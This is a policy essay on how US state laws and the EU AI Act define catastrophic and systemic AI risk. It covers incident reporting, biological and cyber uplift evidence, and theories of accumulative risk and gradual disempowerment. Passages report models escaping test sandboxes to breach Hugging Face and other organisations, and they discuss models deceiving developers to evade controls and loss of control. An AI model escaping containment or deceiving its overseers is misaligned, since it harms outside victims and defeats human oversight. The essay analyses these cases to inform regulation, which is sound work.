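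| A deepfake campaign swings an election | No | Arguable | No | Does not count |
| An autonomous cyberattack costs 10,000 firms $1.2 billion | Probably | Arguable | Yes, if nobody supervised it | Arguable, but probably counts |
| Voice-clone fraud takes $1,100 from each of a million people | Only if added together | Doubtful | Yes, if nobody supervised it | Arguable, but probably does not count |

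**The pathogen.** The legislature had this case in mind. The law can apply even though a human planned and carried out the attack, because the condition about human oversight covers only cyberattacks and the listed crimes. The developer's best defence would be that the attacker could have found the same information in a library. If the ricin plot in Gujarat had succeeded, for example, the chatbot's developer might have argued that the doctor also used ordinary search engines. The state could reply that a textbook doesn't answer questions or correct a reader's mistakes. The committee similarly argues that a model can combine scattered information and guide someone through the steps. A court would have to decide whether that guidance is "substantially similar" to what was already public.

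The suicides involve the same number of deaths, but 60 people who die in different places over a year are not victims of a single incident. A lawyer might argue that the incident was the release of one faulty update, which reached all 60. Even then, the model would need to have done something on the list, and it did not help with a weapon or evade anyone's control. Encouraging a suicide is a crime in California, but it is separate from murder, and of the two only murder is on the list.

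A court is unlikely to accept the argument that "arising from a single incident" applies only to property damage, even though the phrase comes right after those words in the text. The list of conduct is part of the same phrase, so on that reading the list would not limit which deaths count, and any 51 deaths to which a model contributed would qualify. The July draft would not have covered this case either, because its 60 deaths fell short of the draft's minimum.

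If a campaign deceives voters in an election but nobody dies or loses property, the harm is zero by the law's measure, however much the result matters. If the campaign set off a riot that killed 60 people, the deaths would meet the threshold, but the conduct still wouldn't be on the law's list, because deceiving voters is not murder, assault, extortion or theft. The law also might not apply to the software, since a specialised image or video generator may not be a frontier model.

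In the cyberattack, the average loss is $120,000 per firm, or $1.2 billion across all 10,000 networks. If one AI agent exploits the same flaw in all of them over a weekend, most people would call that one incident. If it breaks into them one by one over eight months, it is less clear whether that is still one incident. The law counts both tangible and intangible property, which probably includes destroyed data, but it is less certain that it includes lost sales or the wages of staff who repair the damage. If those made up $300 million of the total, the remaining $900 million would fall short of the law's minimum.

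The condition about human oversight excludes attacks that a person actively supervises. An attacker who launches the agent and goes to bed has probably exercised no meaningful supervision, but the same damage would fall outside the definition if the attacker watched the attack and redirected it every hour. Skilled attackers are likely to work in this more hands-on way for now. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results from the best hacking models may depend on how well people direct them and check their work. The July draft would have avoided this problem because it covered a model that merely assisted in a cyberattack.

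**The fraud** totals $1.1 billion, nearly as much as the cyberattack, and the law expressly lists theft by false pretense. But a million phone calls to a million people look like a million incidents. A prosecutor could argue that one system running one operation is a single incident. The developer would answer that the legislature considered the words "scheme, or course of conduct" and removed them, and courts often take such a deletion as a clue to legislators' intent. The case would also require that the gang left the model to run the calls on its own and that a frontier model did the talking. It would fail if a small program only cloned the voices while humans spoke.

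### What large developers have to do

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that covers ten subjects. These include how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and explain any important change within 30 days.

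Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests, then has to comply with its own framework. This lets the rules keep up with the technology, but it also gives developers a reason to be vague. A company that promises to have five outside biologists examine every model breaks the law if it uses four, while one that promises "appropriate expert review" would be much harder to catch.

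Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* before or when it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and of the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of risks that arise before release, when only their own staff are using a model.

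Developers also have to report *critical safety incidents*. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
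- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) that results in death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only incident developers must report before anyone has been hurt. The July draft would also have required them to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights. Under the final law, if a foreign spy agency steals a model, the developer doesn't have to report the theft until it leads to an injury. This is a serious weakness in a law about rare disasters, because most of the evidence about such disasters will come from near misses. Weil's proposal for punitive damages depends on courts hearing about near misses, and these laws will reveal few of them.

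Illinois adds an annual audit from January 1, 2028. The auditor and developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers compliance with the law, including whether the developer keeps the promises in its framework, but not whether those promises are enough to make the model safe.

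California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers or violations. New York's law has no such protection.

Only the state attorney general can sue for violations of the publishing and reporting duties. Penalties in California go up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The hypothetical developer described earlier would not spend $200 million a year on security because most of the loss from an attack would fall on others, and a fine of this size would not change that decision.

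The published documents could matter more than the fines. All three laws leave other legal claims intact, so the family of someone killed in an attack could still sue for negligence. The family could use the developer's framework to show what precautions it thought necessary, and an audit to show which ones it skipped.

### Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

The pathogen case depends entirely on expert-level help. Much of the early evidence concerned what models can write. The committee cites a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialist training questioned chatbots for an hour. The chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and explained how someone might obtain them. But nobody tried to follow the instructions, and a plausible written plan can still fail in a laboratory.

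*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this step with a randomised trial. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most involved no more than ten people or only brief tasks. In this trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resembled parts of building a virus. One group could use mid-2025 AI models, and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick the comparison with the most striking result.

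AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks (5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it). This eases the fear that a chatbot could turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is much less informative about smaller effects, because so few people in either group succeeded. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

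A simple formula shows what such a trial can contribute to an estimate of catastrophic risk. If there are *N* serious attempts at an attack each year, each has a chance *p* of succeeding without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by *u*, then the expected number of extra successful attacks each year is

*N* × *p* × (*u* − 1)

Suppose there are two serious attempts a year, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing more than 50 people (both figures are invented). AI then adds one successful attack every 1,250 years on average if *u* is 1.4, and one about every 310 years if *u* is 2.6. It adds none if *u* is 1 or less.

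The trial measures something like *u* for novices, using models that are now more than a year old. It can't measure *N* or *p*, and *N* could rise if people who would once have given up decide to try. The attackers who matter most may not be novices, and a trial of beginners can't show whether a trained biologist would gain more or less from a chatbot than they do. A biologist who lacks one skill could gain more than a beginner who lacks all of them, or could gain less because the chatbot has little to add to an expert's knowledge.

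Developers also assess their own models, and some, including Anthropic, publish the results in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities and limits. SB 53 lets a developer use a system card as its transparency report. Newsom's expert group, quoted in the California State Senate press release, found that the companies' own reporting in 2025 showed "concerning capability jumps across threat categories".

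Such findings don't contradict the trial, because a model can improve on written tests without making beginners much better in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues ran their trial partly because leading models already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge. System cards are also companies' judgments of their own products. SB 53 gives outsiders some protection by prohibiting developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The provision deters lying but does little about tests that were too easy or measured the wrong thing.

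### Whether AI makes large cyberattacks more likely

Hacking is easier to study than bioterrorism because evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network without endangering anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

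Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence. Epoch AI concluded that the model's improvement at exploiting flaws, which means writing code that uses them to break in, was real and large, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. It could not tell how much the model had improved at finding flaws, because Anthropic had committed more than $100 million to a programme for securing important software, and spending that much more on the search would uncover more flaws even with an ordinary model.

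Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported in May that the early fears already looked overblown to some security professionals. But a month without a catastrophe is even weaker evidence about rare events than the decades without a mass poisoning. Anthropic had also limited the model to selected organisations, so few criminals could have used it.

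A test of exploits can show that a model can do one part of a catastrophic attack, but not that someone will direct it at 10,000 firms, that their defences will fail together, or that losses will exceed $1 billion. The same model also helps defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. Still, the evidence that AI helps attackers is stronger for hacking than for biology, because evaluators have watched models carry out the digital steps themselves, while a biological attacker still has to succeed with physical materials.

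### Whether the laws neglect present harm

Critics of frontier model laws say these laws neglect people whom AI is already hurting. They can cite the California committee's own analysis, which lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among the effects that have already appeared, and describes widespread harm from malicious actors or loss of control as less established and still debated. SB 53 addresses the second group. Of the five invented cases, the two that clearly fall outside the definition are also the closest to current events, since one family already blames a chatbot for a suicide and campaigns already use deepfakes.

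Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, told the Daily Herald that the harms it covers are not theoretical. The evidence on hacking gives this claim some support, while the evidence on biology gives it less but doesn't refute it.

Their better argument is that companies can follow a narrow law and states can enforce it. California's lawyer would not say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris parody, but a developer can easily work out how much computing power it has used and whether it has published a framework. The attorney general can show that a required document is missing without identifying a victim, proving a causal link or judging anyone's politics.

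The threshold is only partly precise. "Expert-level", "meaningful" and "single incident" are all open to dispute, which is why two of the five cases have no certain answer. It is also harder to tell whether a company follows its framework than whether it has one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits should help, but only from 2028.

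The laws' precision comes mainly from their thresholds for computing power and revenue, which could stay the same if the laws covered some present harms. A state could require large developers to report clusters of suicides among people who had discussed killing themselves with a chatbot. Drug companies already report deaths among patients without first proving that the drug was responsible. Restoring the words "scheme, or course of conduct" would bring in some large frauds, where each victim can name the sum they lost. Election manipulation would be harder to cover because someone would have to decide which political messages were deceptive enough to report, and AB 2839 failed over much the same question. There is therefore a good argument for excluding election manipulation, but a fairly weak one for excluding suicides and fraud.

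Adding these harms would still have drawbacks. The state offices that receive the reports are small or new to the subject, and they could miss a warning of an attack among many reports of common harms. Companies would probably also fight a broader law harder.

One defence of SB 53, in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, is that the state should begin with structured transparency and use what it learns to design later rules. This makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but the state will learn only about the events that companies have to report. California's emergency services office is due to publish its first annual summary of critical safety incidents in 2027. If the summary contains very few incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether frontier models caused little harm or most of the harm fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

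## Whether manipulation and discrimination count as systemic risks

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce *systemic risk*. Unlike the laws in the three American states, which regulate many of the same models, the Act sets no minimum number of victims or dollar amount of damage, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. Developers, regulators and campaigners have therefore argued about which harms the term covers. Much of the argument has been about discrimination and manipulation, which can each have a small effect on millions of people.

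### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) reproduce in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has three parts. A systemic risk must:

- be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models;
- have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
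- be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", which runs from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

Under the second part, a risk can be systemic because a model reaches many people, even if it harms each of them only a little. Fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, and "society as a whole" could include trust in elections. The first part is harder to satisfy because weak models can discriminate too, so a developer might argue that discrimination is not specific to the most capable models.

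The Act's recitals, introductory passages that explain its purpose but impose no duties, support a broad reading of "systemic risk". Recital 110 lists harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as possible systemic risks. It also states that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model with equivalent capabilities or impact.

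### How discrimination left the required list

A voluntary code of practice, rather than the Act itself, lists the risks that every developer must assess. Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code. Signing it gives a developer a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act, and developers that don't sign must show this by other means. The experts published three drafts and a final text.

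| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Discrimination | Required | Required if illegal and large-scale | Optional | Required only if the developer identifies it as systemic |
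| Nonconsensual intimate images | Undecided | Secondary list | Optional | Required only if the developer identifies them as systemic |

Manipulation stayed on the required list throughout drafting, but its definition narrowed. The first draft included loss of trust in the media, which is a diffuse effect. The final text covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A campaign that used a persuasive chatbot to mislead voters would fit. The liar's dividend probably wouldn't, because it can grow without anyone planning it. The final code therefore treats manipulation as a targeted attack and leaves most of the diffuse effect to the secondary process.

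The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows how the experts chose the required risks. They looked for risks where harm arrives quickly, sets off further harm, or is hard to reverse, or where a small group can cause great damage. An engineered pathogen has all four features, while a hiring model that slightly disadvantages one group of applicants may have none, however many people it affects. The experts also considered whether a model's developer could assess the risk. In December 2024, they still thought discrimination belonged on the list.

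They moved it to the optional list in March 2025. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, objected that privacy violations and threats to democratic processes had become optional too. Developers now had to define *risk tiers*, or levels of danger, only for the required risks. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, a participant at a workshop on the draft said requirements on companies needed to be reduced so that Europe wouldn't miss out on AI innovations.

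Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also criticized the balance of the first draft in *EU AI Act*. It warned that putting so much effort into some of the listed categories would leave too few resources for risks better supported by recent evidence.

### The lawmakers' letter and the drafters' reasons

In late March 2025, eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for it. The eight included Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, and Carme Artigas, who negotiated for the member states. They wrote that nobody had intended these assessments to be voluntary.

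In their view, the experts had confused two steps. Under the Act, a model's capabilities or impact determine whether it is regulated. If it is, the developer has to assess every systemic risk the model poses, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators added that only legislators may change the essential rules of an EU law, and they urged Virkkunen to reject the code if it didn't respect those rules. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other groups made similar objections.

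The experts had given their reasons before the negotiators wrote. The Center for Democracy and Technology's critique, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), quotes their view that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". The experts also thought that *downstream providers*, the companies that build products on a model, should be responsible for uses that violate people's rights. Their reasoning, as summarised by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, was that a developer can't know everything that others will do with a general-purpose model.

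The experts have a good case on the literal wording. The phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" appears in the definition of the risk, not only in the rules for choosing which models to regulate. In their letter, the negotiators stress the list of harms in the definition and say little about that phrase.

But if every systemic risk had to come from cutting-edge capabilities, as a strict reading requires, there could be little point in designating some models. The Commission can designate a model because of its impact, even if its capabilities are unremarkable, and the developer of such a model might then have nothing to assess. The strict reading is also hard to reconcile with Recital 110, which names discriminatory content. Although a recital can't override an article, it can help clarify what an unclear one means.

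There is also some evidence that discrimination can grow with capability. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones did but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Other kinds of bias may shrink as models improve, but given this result, developers can't rule out discrimination without testing for it.

The Act therefore allows discrimination to count as a systemic risk but doesn't require every developer to treat it as one. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), labelling a legal duty "optional" was a bigger mistake than leaving discrimination off the required list. Its preamble still included a warning that gaps in the code did not excuse developers from assessing systemic risks.

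### Who is able to find the harm

The argument about downstream providers is partly factual, and a hypothetical example helps to test it. Suppose employers use products built on one model to screen job applicants, and members of a minority send them 10 million applications a year. If the model lowers each application's chance of leading to an interview from 10% to 9%, the group loses 100,000 interviews a year. An employer that receives 200 of these applications would invite about 18 people instead of 20, and neither the employer nor any applicant could distinguish that difference from chance.

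The experts were partly right. A software company that serves thousands of employers could detect the pattern. Unlike the model's developer, it also knows what the jobs require, which matters because a difference in scores isn't always discrimination.

A software company that finds the bias may still be unable to remove it if it comes from the underlying model, and the third draft required the model's developer to tell the company very little about the training data. CDT points out that the Act's risk-management duty for "high-risk" systems covers only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. Some products also fall outside the high-risk category. The developer may then be the only company able to fix the problem, yet have no specific duty to look for it.

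The downstream argument also doesn't explain why manipulation stayed on the required list. The British experiments found that a chatbot's persuasiveness depends heavily on the instructions and added software a downstream company gives it. If that excuses developers from assessing discrimination, it should also excuse them from assessing manipulation. The experts' other criteria explain manipulation's place on the list better, since a single campaign can direct manipulation at a whole electorate and may do so quickly.

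The EU's later ban on nudify tools supports both sides of the dispute over whether other laws are sufficient. It shows that legislators can deal with a particular harm directly, without relying on a developer's risk assessment. But they would have had less reason to pass the ban if the laws in force in March 2025 had been enough.

### What the final code requires

The final code has a list of four "specified" risks that developers must always assess:

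- **weapons:** helping people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or causing accidents with such materials;
- **loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- **cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- **harmful manipulation:** the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs described above.

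Developers must also look for other systemic risks. They first list possible risks. The code's examples include discrimination, nonconsensual intimate images, and risks to privacy, public mental health and democratic processes. Developers then analyse the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic.

In the hiring example, the developer would have to consider discrimination at the first step. At the second, it would probably note that the harm grows with the model's reach, which the final code counts as a relevant feature. But the code also lists as an essential feature that the risk be "specific to high-impact capabilities". A developer could conclude that the risk isn't systemic because older models discriminate just as much, and stop there. It would have to describe its process in a *Model Report* to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these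 models.

If the developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, most of the duties for the four specified risks apply. It must write scenarios, test the model, normally bring in outside evaluators, and hold back the model unless it judges the risk acceptable. For the four specified risks, the developer must also set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached, but for other risks it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. That flexibility makes sense for discrimination, which doesn't rise in neat steps as a model becomes more capable, but it also makes a lenient standard harder to challenge.

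ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that advised on the drafting, welcomes the result in its *GPAI Code of Practice* and considers that the text no longer treats fundamental rights as secondary. That is true of the labels, since the word "optional" has gone, but a developer can still justify not assessing the risk of discrimination, which it can't do for cyberattacks. ALLAI's main criticism is that the code lets companies decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, which applies equally to all the risks.

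Even so, the code covers harms that the American laws exclude, such as separate suicides after chatbot conversations. A developer following the EU code would have to consider public mental health before releasing its next model. The code also requires companies to report violations of fundamental rights as serious incidents within 15 days of learning that a model was involved.

### Elections under the Digital Services Act

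The Digital Services Act (DSA), one of the laws the experts relied on, already requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess diffuse harms. Every year, they must assess the risks they create for elections, civic debate, fundamental rights, public health and children, among other things, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.

This approach avoids some of the problems that defeated California's election laws. Nobody has to show that a particular video deceived voters, and a platform can respond to a wave of fakes by changing how it recommends posts instead of ruling on each one within 72 hours. The drawback is that the law doesn't specify how much risk to an election is too much.

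Enforcement of the election duty has produced little so far. An early analysis cited by CDT found that the platforms' first risk reports concentrated on what users post and neglected the platforms' design, including their algorithms. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened a case against TikTok over its handling of election risks. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not issued a final decision against any platform over those risks. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data.

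The Commission moved much faster in a case about addictive design. In April 2024 it challenged a TikTok programme that rewarded users for watching videos, and by August TikTok had agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently. Addiction is also a diffuse harm, but the Commission could easily establish that TikTok had launched the programme without first submitting a risk assessment. Proving that a platform did too little to protect an election is much harder, because the Commission has to judge how well the platform's measures worked.

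The DSA also leaves out many AI developers. A company that builds a model has no duties under the act unless it also runs a very large platform or search engine, as CDT notes. The Commission was able to open a case over Grok's sexual images in January 2026 because they appeared on X. It could not have opened such a case against a company that only sold access to an image model.

### Persuasion in companies' safety frameworks

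AI companies have faced the same choice in their own safety frameworks, which commit them to testing models for particular dangers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Gradual damage to public debate would not easily meet these conditions. OpenAI planned to address persuasion through usage rules, including limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

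Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The resulting harm has to be severe in scale, so the threshold doesn't cover every persuasive chatbot. Unlike OpenAI's criteria, it includes severe harm that builds up over many conversations.

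The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and for AI systems that automate AI research. They set none for persuasion, although Anthropic had published research on how persuasive its models were and its usage policy restricted election-related misuse.

These differences matter less in Europe. All three companies have signed the EU code, according to ALLAI, so they have committed to assessing harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks omit it. This commitment is probably the clearest practical effect of keeping manipulation on the required list. xAI signed the safety chapter too, while Meta refused to sign any of the code.

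No such commitment fills the gap on discrimination. *Civil society's urgent warning* examined the company frameworks that the experts had cited as models for the code and found that only one made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. It also found that Google's and Meta's left out bias. The code builds on what companies were already doing, so its required list unsurprisingly resembles theirs. Familiar methods make the rules easier to follow, but the fact that companies haven't tested for a harm is weak evidence that it is unimportant.

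### The first enforcement cases

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. For a developer with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation.

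The Commission's first cases look likely to concern cyberattacks by AI systems. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for details in October. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes this as the first test of the rules. Bloomberg has since reported that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' answers.

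These incidents involve two of the four specified risks, cyber offence and loss of control. They are neither targeted attacks in the usual sense nor diffuse harms, because no person is reported to have chosen the victims, but each breach was a distinct event with an identifiable victim. Hugging Face had earlier worried that the code's first draft would divert resources from risks with stronger evidence. Its own breach doesn't refute that concern, but it shows how quickly the evidence can change.

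The companies may argue that the Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text gives this view some support, because developers must assess risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. But the companies meant to keep these tests away from the real world, and no court has decided whether an accidental escape changes a test's legal status.

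Whatever the outcome, these cases won't settle what developers owe to people whom a model harms only slightly. The AI Office learned of the breaches because the companies noticed and disclosed them. Nothing comparable would alert it to a model that deprived members of a minority of 100,000 interviews. The Office would have to read the developer's Model Report, see that the developer had not treated discrimination as a systemic risk, and be willing to challenge that judgement.

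## Whether diffuse harms can add up to a catastrophe

A biased hiring model falls outside most rules on catastrophic risk because it could not wreck a society by itself. Some researchers think lawmakers should consider what many such harms could do together. If small harms can combine into a disaster, reducing them also helps prevent catastrophes, and lawmakers have less need to choose between the two aims.

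### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential catastrophe is one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes two ways AI could cause one. *Decisive* risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a machine far more intelligent than people. In one thought experiment, someone tells such a machine to make paperclips, and it seizes the world's resources to make more of them. *Accumulative* risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken a society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

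Kasirzadeh's argument for accumulative risk has five steps:

1. Many different AI systems cause disruptions that are serious locally but could not end civilization alone.
2. The economy, politics and the military depend on each other, so trouble in one spreads to the others.
3. The disruptions make each other worse.
4. As the damage builds up, society becomes less able to repair it.
5. Past some threshold, a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

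Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Unstable markets crash, people riot, and years of disinformation make it hard to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

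The shock in this story is a targeted attack. Blackouts on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society, so we can't tell from the scenario how much the earlier harms contributed. A smaller shock, of a kind that countries have survived before, would have made the point better. But the story shows how the two policy aims could support each other. Suppose there is a 2% chance of such an attack each year and a 10% chance that a weakened society never recovers from it (both figures are invented). The yearly risk of collapse is then 0.2%, and legislators could halve it by halving either the chance of an attack or the chance that society never recovers.

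The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes a combination of events that is merely bad in total. For Ord, an existential catastrophe is the moment when humanity fails. His difference with Kasirzadeh is partly one of wording, because a decisive moment can have slow causes. Ord also describes climate change as a gradual process in which the small effects of everyone's choices add up, and he could call the blackout in Kasirzadeh's story the decisive moment. In practice, the two views differ in what people would try to prevent. Someone who thought only about the final event would protect the power grid, while Kasirzadeh would also address the distrust and unemployment that made the blackout so destructive.

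### Whether the harms feed on each other

The first two steps of the argument are fairly easy to accept, so most of the dispute is about whether harms reinforce each other and whether societies can repair the damage. A simple model shows how these questions are related. Let *D* be the damage so far, *h* the new harm each year, *r* the share of the damage that society repairs each year, and *a* the extra harm that existing damage causes, as a share of *D*. Then

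next year's damage = *D* + *h* − *rD* + *aD*

If *a* is smaller than *r*, the damage levels off at *h*/(*r* − *a*). Otherwise, it grows without limit. In the following example, which uses invented figures, AI adds 2 points of damage each year, society repairs 10% of the total each year, and collapse becomes possible at 50 points.

| Extra harm from existing damage (*a*) | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Long run |
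|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 13 | 19 | Levels off at 20 |
| 5% | 9 | 16 | 31 | Levels off at 40 |
| 12% | 10 | 22 | 81 | No limit |

Only the society in the last row reaches 50 points, after about 21 years. Harms that merely coexist could also reach 50 if they were large enough, since with 6 points of new damage a year the total would level off at 60. But harm from AI does not lead to collapse just because it continues for a long time.

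The three societies look almost the same after five years, and no survey of something like public trust could reliably distinguish 8 points from 10. Measuring how quickly a society recovers from a one-off shock would be more informative. Half of the added damage would be gone after about 7 years in the first row and 14 in the second, while in the third the damage would never go away. Ecologists likewise treat slower recovery as a warning that a lake or forest is close to a tipping point. Kasirzadeh lists finding such warning signs for AI as an open problem.

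Kasirzadeh does not estimate these quantities, leaves the critical thresholds for later work, and calls for simulations and historical data to test the idea. The paper's chart of rising risk has no units of time. The trust experiments described earlier give only hints. Warnings about deepfakes made people doubt real videos, so one harm can lead to another, but the German newspaper's readers turned to a source they knew, which looks like a small corrective response.

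One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that none of those civilizations was as interconnected as the modern world, in which COVID-19 quickly grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic also supports the objection, because the same connections helped scientists develop and distribute vaccines, and most economies recovered.

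The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is realistic and makes careful monitoring more important. That is a good reason to collect data, but it isn't evidence that the harms are heading towards a collapse. The theory is also hard to refute because it allows for temporary recoveries while risk rises overall. Its supporters could treat even ten years of improving trust as one of these recoveries. To make the theory testable, they would have to name an indicator, a threshold and a period in advance.

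### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their future without an attack or a collapse. Its central idea is that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people, and that they would lose this reason if AI replaced human work and thought (restated briefly in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, 2025).

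Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Past machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, but AI could eventually do nearly all mental work. If it did, wages would no longer give people much influence over what the economy produces.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given governments a reason to educate them and extend their rights. *Rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. It could also use AI for policing, and would then no longer have to worry about officers refusing orders.

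The harm an ideology could do has been limited because a community that destroyed itself could not keep spreading its beliefs. AI systems could remove that limit, since they could keep spreading an ideology even after it had ruined the people who believed it.

This can happen without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on slow human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival countries. Fixing a problem in one area can also create a weakness in another. For example, if a government supports people who have lost their wages, they become dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The milder outcome is that people are rich but have little say in how their society develops, and the worse one is that they can't afford land, energy or food.

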